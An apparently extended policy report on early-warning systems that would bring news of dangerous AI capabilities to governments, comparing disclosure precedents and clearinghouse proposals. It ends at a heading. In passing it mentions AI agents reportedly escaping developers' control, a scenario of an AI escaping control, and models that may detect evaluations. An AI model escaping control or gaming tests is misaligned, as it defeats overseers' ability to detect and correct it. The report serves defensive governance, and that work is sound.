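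Pilots can report only what they are able to notice, so their reports could not make up for what Boeing left out of the pilots' manual for the 737 MAX. The aircraft had software that could push its nose down automatically, which the manual did not mention. Pilots generally learned about it after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. Some American pilots then complained to NASA's system about the aircraft and its documentation, but in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing another 157. The software contributed to both accidents.

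### Review of cryptography papers

In the 1970s university researchers began publishing serious work on cryptography, a field that intelligence agencies had dominated. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society of engineers that papers at one of its conferences might break arms-export rules. The next year the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventions, one by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. It withdrew both orders after protests.

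The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, wanted something less confrontational. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed a study group of academics and the NSA's top lawyer, which proposed a voluntary scheme in February 1981. Authors would send the NSA their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes or a delay and explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed, but authors could refuse. In a dispute, a committee of five could advise both sides. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from nominees of the National Academy of Sciences.

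Davida, a member of the study group, dissented. He thought the NSA had not proved its claims of harm, and that restraints would slow down research civilians needed to protect their own data. Many researchers took part anyway, and by most accounts the NSA asked for few changes. The agency saw new work early, and academics kept the right to publish.

Other parts of the government had not accepted the same limits. In early 1987 the Army obtained a secrecy order on an identification method by three Israeli researchers, who had already presented it publicly. Officials soon withdrew the order, reportedly with the NSA's help.

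The scheme had more trouble with a company's research. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by its employee Ralph Merkle on new encryption methods. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it and set no end date for the request. Xerox agreed, but copies had already gone to outside reviewers. One of them gave the paper to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet. Any one person who had a copy and disagreed with the request could defeat it by releasing the paper.

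The NSA was also unusually well placed to judge what it received, because its reviewers might well know more about the subject than the author did. British intelligence had secretly invented public-key cryptography (which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key) a few years before academics did. The NSA and IBM had understood one powerful way of breaking codes since the 1970s, well over a decade before university researchers published it.

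### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 am on 26 April 1986. Soviet authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat the following afternoon but told no foreign government. On the morning of 28 April, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, set off radiation alarms. They first suspected a leak at their own plant. When Swedish diplomats asked, Soviet officials denied knowing of any accident. Soviet media confirmed the accident at 9 pm that evening, more than 67 hours after the explosion, in a few sentences that did not give its date.

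Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it came into force a month later. If an accident may send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border, a government that has joined must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and later provide details such as the likely cause, the weather and any measurements. Governments may choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons.

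The Convention requires each country to name a contact point that is available at all times. Governments that report an accident can only hope that others will do the same for them. The Convention has no inspectors and no penalty for failing to report, and the country where the accident happened is the first to judge whether it matters to other countries.

In autumn 2017, as in 1986, Europe learned of a radioactive release from its own instruments. Monitoring stations across the continent picked up ruthenium-106, which does not occur naturally. European scientists traced it to the southern Urals, and later research pointed to Mayak, a Russian plant that processes nuclear fuel. Russian authorities notified nobody and denied that there had been an accident. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report.

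### Comparing the systems

| System | Who reports to whom | Protection for the reporter | What came out of it | Where it broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure | Researchers to vendors or CERT/CC | An embargo, but no special immunity | Fixes that are ready when the public hears | Companies left out US authorities over Spectre and Meltdown |
| Cyber threat sharing | Companies and agencies to ISACs, CISA and each other | Antitrust exemption, confidentiality and some protection from lawsuits | Millions of technical warnings of mixed value | Members left, a few contributors dominated, and the law lapsed twice |
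| Aviation reporting | Pilots and other staff to NASA | Confidentiality and limited immunity from penalties | Alerts and more than two million reports | Pilots could not report a feature that Boeing had not described |
| Cryptography review | Authors to the NSA | Freedom to refuse | Early sight of research, with few requests for changes | A leaked paper, and secrecy orders from elsewhere in government |
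| Nuclear notification | Governments to the IAEA and affected countries | None beyond the expectation of similar treatment | Fixed contacts and an agreed list of facts to report | No way to make a government admit an accident |

Most of these systems deal with problems that nobody wants, such as processor flaws that leak passwords or hazards that could cause a pilot to fly into a mountain. Once the right people know about the problem, everyone can work to remove it. An AI developer, by contrast, may have spent years and a great deal of money giving a model an ability that worries officials. The developer plans to sell that ability, so telling the government early could reduce its sales or bring restrictions.

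Cryptography is the closest precedent in this respect, because cryptographers, like AI developers, had something valuable that they wanted to release. Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA a similar role today, reviewing work that developers submit voluntarily. But in 1981 the NSA could often judge a paper from what it already knew, whereas a developer now usually understands its model better than any official does. A model can also change during review, unlike a finished paper. Finally, the cryptography scheme was meant to keep knowledge from spreading, but a warning about an AI model helps a bank or hospital only if the NSA passes it on.

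Coordinated disclosure works very well for individual flaws that an AI model finds. When Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker could repair it, and Anthropic's partners could follow the steps that researchers have used for decades. But the model's general ability to find flaws has no owner who could patch it. Everyone whose software it could attack would have to prepare, and that is far too many people to keep an embargo. Developers could still borrow the order in which coordinators notify people, starting with those who can repair the most widely used software, then the agencies and companies that protect essential services, and only then the public.

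A bank that shares a hacker's internet address through a threat-sharing program is usually reporting somebody else's wrongdoing, whereas an AI developer would be describing its own product, perhaps to an agency that also regulates it or buys from it. Computers can process millions of internet addresses, but officials might receive only a few important capability findings a year, and people would have to interpret each one. Because there are so few frontier developers, losing one would do more damage than losing the largest contributor did in 2022.

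NASA's system depends on anonymity, which is hard to provide for reports about AI capabilities. A report from one of many thousands of pilots is hard to trace, but a report about a new model with exceptional hacking skills might fit only two or three companies. An AI employee also has more to fear from their employer than from a regulator, and immunity from government penalties would not stop the company from firing or suing them. NASA's approach is better suited to near misses. Many of the cases in which California says OpenAI lost control of its agents may have resembled the altitude mistakes that pilots report every day. Reporting to a body that cannot punish them might also appeal to developers who remember the export controls of June 2026.

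The comparison with nuclear accidents is weakest on detection. Radiation from Chernobyl crossed borders, and a Swedish plant measured it before Moscow disclosed the accident. An unreleased AI model gives neighbouring countries nothing to measure, so a government could stay silent about one for much longer. Governments could still copy the permanent contact points and the list of facts to report from the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, without agreeing to more difficult commitments.

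## Proposals for a clearinghouse for capability reports

CERT/CC receives reports of software flaws and passes them on, but no American office has a clear mandate to do the same with reports of what a new AI model can do. Researchers have proposed a clearinghouse for such capability reports since 2023. The clearinghouse that the US government opened in July 2026 handles software flaws, not model capabilities.

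### Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities

The most detailed design would apply the steps of coordinated disclosure to dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that could seriously threaten public safety or security but may also help defenders. Kraprayoon, O’Brien and Ee (2024) summarised it for Congress in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*. It has three roles:

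- Finders discover what a model can do. They include the developer's staff, outside evaluators, government testers and independent researchers.
- A coordinator receives their reports, judges how urgent each one is and passes it on.
- Defenders can reduce the danger or put the ability to good use. They include government agencies, AI developers, cloud-computing companies and companies that make DNA to order.

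Congress would require developers of the most advanced models to report their test results. Everyone else could report voluntarily through an online form, and employees who did so would have legal protection from retaliation.

A report would identify the model, list every test for dual-use capabilities with its result, and describe the safeguards and the computing power used in training. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, since a thief could use these to build a competing system. The proposed contents do not include the planned release date, which officials would need to work out how much time they have before release.

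Kraprayoon and colleagues estimate that the coordinator would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. That comes to $80,000 per report if there are 100 reports and $8,000 if there are 1,000. With 1,000 reports, each employee would handle about 67 a year, which would leave little time to question how a developer ran its tests. The budget is close to the $10 million a year that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre gets for all its work.

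Kraprayoon and colleagues would put the coordinator in the Bureau of Industry and Security, partly because it already received reports under President Biden's executive order. That reason disappeared when President Trump revoked the order. The bureau also administers export controls, and after the controls on Anthropic in June 2026, a developer might hesitate to send it an alarming test result. The testing centre, which they also considered, now looks like the better choice. Its parent institute is not a regulator, but the centre would need more staff and more certainty about its place in government.

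The coordinator would send each report to a standing working group on that type of danger, so it would not have to decide each time which agencies to tell. CISA would lead the group on hacking, the health department the one on biological weapons, and the National Nuclear Security Administration the one on nuclear weapons. Some dangers, such as a model that can act on its own for long periods, do not clearly fall under any existing agency, and the coordinator would handle those reports itself.

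### One report from start to finish

To see who would learn what, suppose Congress has adopted the design with a 72-hour deadline, the same limit that a 2022 law sets for reporting serious cyber incidents. On 1 March, a developer tests a half-trained model, which finds three previously unknown flaws in a program that water companies and factories use to control pumps and valves. In a simulated plant, the model uses two of the flaws to open a valve without human help.

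At this point only the developer knows about the flaws and the model's ability to find them. The developer tightens the security around the model's weights and reports the flaws to the software's maker through the usual channel. This report explains exactly what to repair but need not mention that an AI model found the flaws. The developer reports the model's ability to find such flaws to the coordinator.

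The coordinator gets the report on 4 March. Its staff learn which tests the developer ran, how often the model succeeded and what safeguards it has. They then decide how urgent the report is. The design would adapt a system that CISA uses for software flaws, with decisions such as "track", "attend" and "act". The coordinator might only track an ability that worked on a single obsolete program, but this one works on software in current use, so it marks the report "act" and forwards it to CISA's working group.

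On 5 March CISA and the other members, such as the cybersecurity offices of the Energy Department and the Treasury, learn what the model can do and which systems are exposed. The coordinator can remove the testers' names and the details of the company's response plan, since the members do not need them. CISA asks the government's testing centre to repeat the test and may also want to know whether other companies' models can do the same. By 12 March the centre has confirmed the result.

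The agencies can now work with the developer to search other industrial programs for similar flaws. They can ask the developer to delay the release or restrict who gets the model, but the reporting system gives them no power to require either. If they think an attack could kill hundreds of people, they take the matter to the president and the National Security Council.

Water companies hear last, once the maker has a fix for them to install, or earlier if they can protect themselves without it, for example by cutting off remote access. Telling thousands of operators sooner would help some of them but make a leak much more likely.

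The maker publishes its fixes on 12 April, and the developer releases the model on 1 May. By then, officials have had 58 days' notice and spent eight of them checking the claim. The coordinator should keep the case open, because the fixes remove three flaws but the model can still find more. If open-weight models still trail closed ones by four to seven months, a similar model could become available for anyone to download between September and December.

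The testing centre would probably get access to the model later than this timetable shows. If it had to wait about two months, as CISA did for Claude Mythos Preview, it would start testing in early May, when customers already had the model. If Congress had not made reporting compulsory, the developer could have told only the software's maker.

### Other designs

Several other proposals would send different information to different people.

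| Proposal | Who receives the information | What it contains | Who sees it next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure | A US government coordinator | Test results, safeguards and computing power | Working groups of agencies and companies |
| British training-run reports | A small government team | Test results and computing power, from before training until after release | Regulators, standards bodies and security advisers, mostly as recommendations |
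| Responsible reporting | Government bodies, other developers and independent experts | Development plans for government only; risks, incidents and safeguards for all three | Each recipient decides how to respond, and the experts advise |
| Public reports ("SeeSay4AI") | Whoever runs the public channel | AI misbehaviour or misuse that people notice | Analysts, perhaps with AI sorting the reports |
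| AI information-sharing centre | A centre led by the Department of Homeland Security | Threats to the security of AI systems | Operators of critical infrastructure |
| Classified channels | Intelligence agencies and developers, in both directions | Signs of attack or misuse, especially by foreign actors | People with security clearances |
| Weekly council | Technical leaders from AI companies and senior security officials | Incidents, near misses, new capabilities and foreign intelligence | One senior White House official |

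Reporting would start earliest in a model's life under the British proposal, *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (Mulani and Whittlestone, 2023), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Developers would voluntarily report before and during training, and before and after release, ideally giving at least a month's notice of both training and release. For Mythos Preview, a month's notice of release would have meant a report by about 7 March 2026, a month before Anthropic announced the model. The earliest firmly dated sign that American officials had heard about the model is from 29 March.

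Mulani and Whittlestone made their proposal just after three AI companies had promised the British government early access to their models. They argue that access cannot replace reports, because reports can describe tests that officials cannot run, contain facts that nobody can learn by using the model, and arrive before training ends. Under the proposal, a policy manager and two experts would read the reports. A team this small could protect secrets well, but it would depend heavily on the developers' own account of their tests.

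*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes also sharing reports with competing developers. Only developers that contribute reports would receive them, which gives each company a reason to join. In the industrial-software case, rival developers would learn that a model could attack such systems, and they could then check their own models for the same ability. But knowing that the ability was achievable might encourage a less careful company to pursue it. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, so the proposal may give some idea of what a developer would accept.

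Kolt and colleagues would let a specialist agency receive reports directly if it suits the subject better than a central office. This could save a day or two when the danger is obvious. A central coordinator is more useful to an outside researcher who has found something alarming but doesn't know which agency to contact.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) suggests collecting reports from the public. He models his scheme, "SeeSay4AI", on "See Something, Say Something", the Department of Homeland Security campaign that asked people to report possible signs of terrorism. He acknowledges that those tips were of limited accuracy and value, but they gave officials information they could not get otherwise. Companies that share a data centre could also warn one another if someone else's AI system disrupted their work. The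 public cannot report on a model it has never used, so the scheme would help mainly with surprises in how people use AI after release.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed the information-sharing centre. A few months earlier, Anthropic had asked the White House for classified and unclassified channels between developers and intelligence agencies. Both proposals concern threats, such as a foreign group trying to steal a model or use it for an attack. A developer could also use a classified channel to report a dangerous new capability, but Anthropic did not propose requiring developers to do so.

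The fastest-moving proposal is a weekly council of company and government experts. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an opinion article in the Oman Observer by a former head of CISA, proposes that these experts meet to ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of recent signs would be. They would write a classified assessment of the evidence for and against each scenario, and the official who received it could order further government tests or convene an emergency response. The council would need no new law or agency, and it could connect incidents that look minor on their own.

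A company could still attend every council meeting without mentioning its unreleased model. The council would therefore work best if companies also had a duty to report, because members could then discuss those reports.

### What exists so far

The industry's Frontier Model Forum comes closest to a clearinghouse for capabilities. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in AI systems, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Elon Musk's xAI or the Chinese developers. A member can use the agreement to warn the others about an alarming test result, but governments are not part of it, so officials hear only what someone chooses to pass on.

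The government's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, comes from Executive Order 14409. Its job is to find and confirm software flaws and help distribute the fixes, and the order covers it in a separate section from the scheme for testing models before release. In the invented case, Gold Eagle would probably receive reports of the three flaws in the industrial program but not the test score showing that the model could find more. Officials might still get a hint if one company suddenly began to report many serious flaws, but they would get no such hint about a model with new biological skills.

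Senator Mark Warner objected from the start that a voluntary clearinghouse would put the banking system and national security at risk. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports that Warner had seen an earlier draft that was stronger than "strictly voluntary". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the only change was to shorten the deadline from 90 days to 30.

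That deadline fell on 2 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and the White House announced Gold Eagle on 14 July. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) quotes an official who said Gold Eagle would keep companies from wasting resources on "fixing or scanning for the same vulnerabilities". Engineers from government and industry would then decide which flaws to fix first. The White House did not name the companies involved.

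It was also unclear who would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive data (SC Media, 2026, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*). Gold Eagle can coordinate repairs but cannot order a company to make them. The White House said it was already collecting reports of flaws from several industries and helping to get patches installed (Mondaq, 2026, *White House Launches “GOLD EAGLE” AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*). A month later, outside experts called the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*).

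By early November CISA and the Treasury had added a tool that receives reports of flaws found by AI, checks them and removes duplicates. Valid reports then go into CISA's existing coordinated disclosure system, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). This is useful because AI models can find flaws faster than people can read about them. None of these accounts gives the number of flaws Gold Eagle has helped to fix, so its effect is hard to judge.

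Gold Eagle could in principle become a clearinghouse for capability reports, since it already connects CISA, the NSA and the Treasury with industry. It would need AI specialists to interpret test results, and it would need the health department to join before it could handle reports on biology.

### Thresholds, secrets and legal risks

#### Deciding what to report

If the reporting threshold is vague, cautious companies may report everything to avoid penalties and overwhelm the coordinator, while others may decide that nothing they have found qualifies. Even a simple scale needs agreed definitions, because one official might take "high" danger to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand. Kraprayoon and colleagues therefore want the Commerce Department's standards institute, developers and security researchers to agree on common terms.

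Slow improvement is another problem, since a model that gets slightly better with each version may never make a jump large enough to trigger a report. Kraprayoon and colleagues propose starting with a "fire alarm" for large jumps and moving to continuous monitoring once there is firmer evidence of danger. Mythos Preview and Astra have provided that evidence for hacking.

Mulani and Whittlestone's fixed reporting dates avoid much of this difficulty, because a company reports at each stage whatever the tests show. But a dangerous result could go unreported for weeks until the next date. A law could require companies to report at every stage, and also immediately when a test result exceeds an agreed threshold.

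#### Trade secrets

Leaving training methods out of reports protects the most valuable secrets. Kolt and colleagues would also let a company report to some agencies and not others, and would keep its development plans from competitors. They concede that it is hard to decide what to leave out, because a new technique for making a model safe can also make it more capable. The US Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, already exempts trade secrets, so the coordinator could refuse to release them.

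Test results are commercially sensitive too. If a report shows that a half-trained model beats every rival at finding flaws, competitors can estimate how good the finished product will be. That is a reason to give rivals less detail than government testers get.

#### Antitrust

Competition law matters mainly when companies talk to one another, so a report that goes only to the government raises few problems. For exchanges between companies, Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest either a legal exemption like the one for sharing information about cyber threats, or a letter from the Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator, promising not to take enforcement action. Either would cover only safety information. Developers that used a shared warning to agree on when to release their models would probably need separate permission.

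#### Liability

A developer may test less if it fears that its report will become evidence in a lawsuit, or that officials will punish it for what its tests revealed. Mulani and Whittlestone suggest telling companies in advance how the government may use their reports. Kolt and colleagues propose legal protection for companies that take part, with penalties for those that misreport deliberately or through negligence. Their proposal resembles the limited immunity that pilots get for reporting their mistakes, and seems better than protecting every company that submits a report.

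Some tests could break the law. A researcher who gets a model to work out nuclear secrets might be handling classified information without permission, and the surest way to prove that a model can design an illegal drug is to make the drug. A reporting law would need to specify who may run such tests and where.

#### Leaks

A criminal or foreign government that obtained a coordinator's files would learn which models were worth stealing. Mulani and Whittlestone propose that only a few trusted officials see full reports, and that anyone else's access to each item be agreed with developers. Anonymous reports could protect companies' reputations, though Kolt and colleagues admit that readers may guess the developer from the tests it ran. They therefore propose removing names only from copies sent to competitors and outside experts.

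Too much secrecy would repeat the mistake chipmakers made with the Spectre and Meltdown flaws, when they gave no advance notice to the officials who had to warn everyone else. Secrecy inside the clearinghouse also can't prevent leaks from people who discover a capability but never report it there. An independent researcher who gets no answer from a developer may publish the finding, so a coordinator that replies quickly could prevent some leaks.

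## How a warning becomes a decision inside government

Even if a capability report reaches the right office within days, it has no effect unless someone notices that it matters, believes it, and takes it to a person with the authority to act. Since the 1960s, scholars have studied how this process fails, mostly in cases of military surprise.

### Why officials leave warnings unused

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter asked why Japan's attack in December 1941 surprised the United States even though American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. She distinguished signals (clues to a particular danger) from noise (the mass of irrelevant or contradictory information around them). In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships were in each. The Americans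 had decoded the request by October, but they had also intercepted Japanese enquiries about other ports and had plenty of evidence pointing to an attack in South-East Asia.

Even a direct warning failed. On 27 November Washington told the Army's commander in Hawaii, Walter Short, that hostile action was possible at any moment. Short was thinking mainly of sabotage, so he had his aircraft parked close together where guards could watch them, which made them easy to bomb. He had told Washington he was on alert against sabotage, but nobody there replied that he had misunderstood.

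Warnings about AI are also harder to judge because the companies that send them sell the models. A commentator quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* said that developers were raising alarms for good reasons but also had economic incentives to "trumpet their capabilities". David Sacks raised a similar doubt about Anthropic in April 2026, although UK AISI's tests soon supported the company's main claim.

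In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that the leaders who receive intelligence make the worst mistakes more often than the people who collect or analyse it. Busy leaders tend to read ambiguous reports in a way that fits the policy they already have.

Betts also doubted that reforms could end such failures, because each reform has drawbacks. Leaders learn to discount analysts who always present the worst case. Colleagues may see an official devil's advocate, a role Langan Riekhof and Lin propose for AI, as objecting only because it is their job. Organisations return to their old habits as the memory of the last failure fades.

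In a later book, *Surprise Attack* (1982), Betts argues that leaders usually get some warning but wait to be more certain because responding is expensive. Israel called up some of its reserves in May 1973 because it feared an Egyptian attack, which did not come. In October its intelligence chiefs mistook similar signs for an exercise, and the government ordered full mobilisation only on the morning that Egypt and Syria attacked.

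### How far 30 days goes

Executive Order 14409 lets developers give the US government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. The timetable below uses assumed figures to illustrate a case in which testers find that a model can exploit flaws in widely used software.

| Step | Days used | Days left |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 14 | 16 |
| Triage | 2 | 14 |
| Briefing senior officials | 3 | 11 |
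| Decision | 4 | 7 |

Officials now have a week to get the software repaired. For comparison, a CISA directive of 2019 gave federal agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in systems that anyone could reach from the internet. If the repairs take that long:

spare time = 30 − (14 + 2 + 3 + 4) − 15 = −8 days

Hospitals would probably need longer, since they cannot switch off equipment that patients depend on. If they took 60 days, they would finish 53 days late.

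If trusted partners then have the model for three weeks before general release, federal agencies finish with 13 days to spare, but hospitals are still 32 days late. A developer that offered only 14 days of access would leave time only for testing.

Governments can most easily save time before the decision is made. SecureBio gave OpenAI preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra after four days and its final report after 18. If government testers also shared preliminary findings after four days, and triage, briefing and decision took one day each, officials would have 23 days left. Federal agencies could then finish their repairs eight days before even the partners got the model.

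Such rearrangements would not help much against a biological threat. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think software defenders may have needed only a few weeks in the case of Mythos, but vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take far longer. Governments would have to start on these, and on screening orders for synthetic DNA, before any particular model gave them a reason to.

### When two alarms in three are false

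Quick results are also more likely to be wrong, and even a good test produces many false alarms when what it detects is rare. Suppose the government tests 40 models a year and two of them make a consequential jump in capability. The test catches 90 per cent of such jumps and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other models.

real alarms = 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 a year

false alarms = 38 × 0.10 = 3.8 a year

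share of alarms that are real = 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 3.8) ≈ 32%

Officials would get five or six alarms a year, of which about one in three would be real. They would also miss a real jump in capability about once every five years. If a quicker test wrongly flagged 20 per cent of ordinary models, fewer than one alarm in five would be real. After a few false alarms, officials might discount the next warning, as Israel did in October 1973.

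Testing the flagged models a second time would greatly reduce false alarms. If the second test were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, about 81 per cent of the models that failed both tests would be real cases. However, officials would miss about two real jumps every five years instead of one. The errors may also not be independent, since a model that can detect one test may well detect the other.

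Officials don't have to wait for the second test before doing anything. A precaution is worth taking if

chance that the alarm is real × harm prevented if it is > cost of the precaution

At a probability of 32 per cent, a precaution is justified if it would prevent harm worth a little more than three times its cost. Questioning the developer or drafting a confidential notice to software makers would easily qualify. Telling hospitals to disconnect their systems should usually wait for the second result. In June 2026 the administration went straight to one of its costliest options, export controls, over a jailbreak whose seriousness Anthropic disputed.

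The real error rates are unknown. Testing bodies could estimate them by recording every alarm and checking months later whether it was justified.

### The encryption warning of December 2026

The US government's most recent test involved encryption, which keeps bank details and private messages secret. While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some encryption methods in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government "promptly" and had consulted it about what to disclose and when. Officials have confirmed that companies disclosed the discoveries. The companies are withholding the exact dates, so outsiders cannot check how prompt the reports were or work out how much lead time the government had.

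The government went public on 2 December, when the NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum encryption. This encryption is meant to withstand quantum computers, experimental machines that could one day break much of today's encryption. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA described the AI discoveries and possible advances in quantum computing as a "significant threat". On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office said in another statement that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

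Both statements can be true. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) explains that the NSA was mainly addressing the people who run classified and military networks. Spies can also store encrypted messages now and read them years later, so a weakness may matter a lot without being urgent for most people. But a bank's security team that read both statements could hardly tell whether it had to act that week.

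Anthropic had added to the confusion two days earlier by announcing a different, theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards, which independent cryptographers said was impractical. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger, and that bitcoin fell sharply while cybersecurity shares rose sharply. Rumours that AI was about to solve a famous mathematical problem related to encryption may have contributed. On 5 December the companies and the administration issued coordinated statements to calm people, and one US official said that "bank accounts are not being drained."

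Repairs will take far longer than any pre-release access period. American and British authorities want to complete the upgrade by the start of 2031, according to *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses*, an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, which have more expertise and money than almost any hospital, plan to finish upgrading their own systems in the first half of 2027.

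The private channel worked much better here than it had with Mythos Preview. Developers reported a finding from unreleased models, and officials turned it into specific advice before anyone is known to have exploited the weaknesses. The problem was the wording of the public warning, which is easy to fix.

### Shortening the path

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, says the government needs three capacities. Situational awareness is the ability to spot new AI capabilities and understand what they mean for the country. Policy agility is the ability to change rules quickly when a risk turns out to be real. Incident response is the ability to limit the damage once something has gone wrong. In April 2026 the administration had some situational awareness, because Anthropic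 had briefed it, but not much policy agility.

#### Technical staff

Governments need people who can read a test result and ask the developer sensible questions about it, but most agencies have few of them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that if civilian agencies can't respond, the job will fall to the military and intelligence agencies, which lean towards secrecy and central control and have little experience of domestic regulation.

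Staff also leave. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (June 2026) described a team changing "on the fly", with Sacks stepping back from daily work and another leading adviser, Sriram Krishnan, about to leave. According to Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, the national cyber director's office reportedly led much of the drafting of the June executive order with a few dozen staff, and some of its AI specialists left soon afterwards. A developer that had built trust with one of these officials would have had to start again with somebody new.

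A permanent unit would depend less on particular individuals. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes one that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers in an emergency. It also recommends that officials regularly interview developers' employees and staff a hotline with people trained to recognise an AI emergency.

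Wasil and colleagues looked for gaps by writing three scenarios and asking at each step what the government could detect and do. In the scenarios, an AI system escapes control, a foreign actor steals a model's weights, and users get past a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In the first, some employees are alarmed by what their company is building but don't know whom to contact, and security officials have heard of the danger but rank it below threats such as China. Scenarios can't show how likely these events are, but they can reveal practical gaps, such as the lack of a known government contact. The Australian government had that problem in September 2026, when OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal went to a public inbox.

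#### Clearances

The cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is classified, so its results may be too. If they are, the person who most needs a warning, such as a water company's head of security, might not be allowed to read it.

The government can give clearances to a few people in each industry in advance. It can also split warnings in two with a "tear line", which intelligence agencies have long used in their reports. The text below the line leaves out secret sources and methods so that more people can read it. In an AI warning, the part above the line could give the model's name and score, and the part below could list the remote connections that water companies should close. The lower part would reach thousands of small utilities that will never have a cleared employee.

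#### Plain briefings

Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's office for intelligence estimates, discovered how badly a vague phrase can mislead. In 1951 his office wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but the colleagues who had agreed on the wording gave him figures ranging from 20 to 80 per cent, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). US intelligence agencies now have standard meanings for such terms, such as 55 to 80 per cent for "likely".

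A briefing on a new model should give the odds in numbers, say how good the evidence is, and state what would happen if the claim were true. An invented example might read as follows:

- The model can take over a small, poorly defended network. We are highly confident, because it did so in 9 of 10 attempts.
- We do not know whether it could beat a well-defended one, because nobody was defending the network in our test.
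- There is a 60 to 70 per cent chance that criminals will have a similar model within seven months.
- Hospitals that still use the affected software could lose access to patient records.
- You need to decide by Friday whether we warn them now or wait for the repair.

A minister can act on this without knowing how the test works. The December encryption statements described a threat as "significant" but not "immediate and widespread", and gave no odds or dates for when it might become serious.

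#### Triggers agreed in advance

Wasil and colleagues recommend written plans with triggers that put them into effect. Egan and colleagues also want contingency plans for AI risks, including one for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements prove inadequate. Planning ahead lets officials argue about what to do before they are short of time.

The choice of trigger still matters. Suppose officials had agreed that CISA would get access within two days to any model that finished UK AISI's simulated corporate attack in at least half of its attempts. The version of Mythos Preview in the institute's April report finished the attack in only 3 of 10 attempts, so the trigger would not have been met until the institute tested another version in May, which finished it in 6. Officials could add a lower trigger for the first model to complete the attack even once, which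 would have covered Mythos Preview in April.

A trigger should also automatically lead to a meeting or a second test, but people should decide whether to take the most disruptive measures, because many alarms may be false.

#### Exercises

In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an invented crisis to see whether their plans work. In 2024, CISA ran two of these exercises with companies, both on AI security incidents. It used what it learned to write a playbook for sharing information, which it published in January 2025. The exercises dealt with attacks and failures, so they give little idea of how officials would handle an alarming test result from an unreleased model.

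NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, suggests more exercises in a plan based on a workshop with more than 400 participants, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Some participants warned that automated attacks and failures by AI agents might unfold faster than people can react.

A rehearsal can reveal problems without leading officials to fix them. From January to August 2019, the US health department led Crimson Contagion, an exercise that imagined a new influenza virus spreading from China. The draft report that October described confusion over which agency was in charge, along with shortages of money and medical supplies. Covid-19 reached the United States about three months later and exposed many of the same problems. Too few officials had acted on the exercise's findings, which is close to what Betts would have predicted. Each finding therefore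 needs a named official responsible for acting on it by a deadline.

An exercise on AI capabilities could give officials an ambiguous test result and a 30-day deadline, then count how many days pass before anyone makes a decision. This would replace the assumed figures in the first illustration with measured ones.

### The Super Intelligence Force

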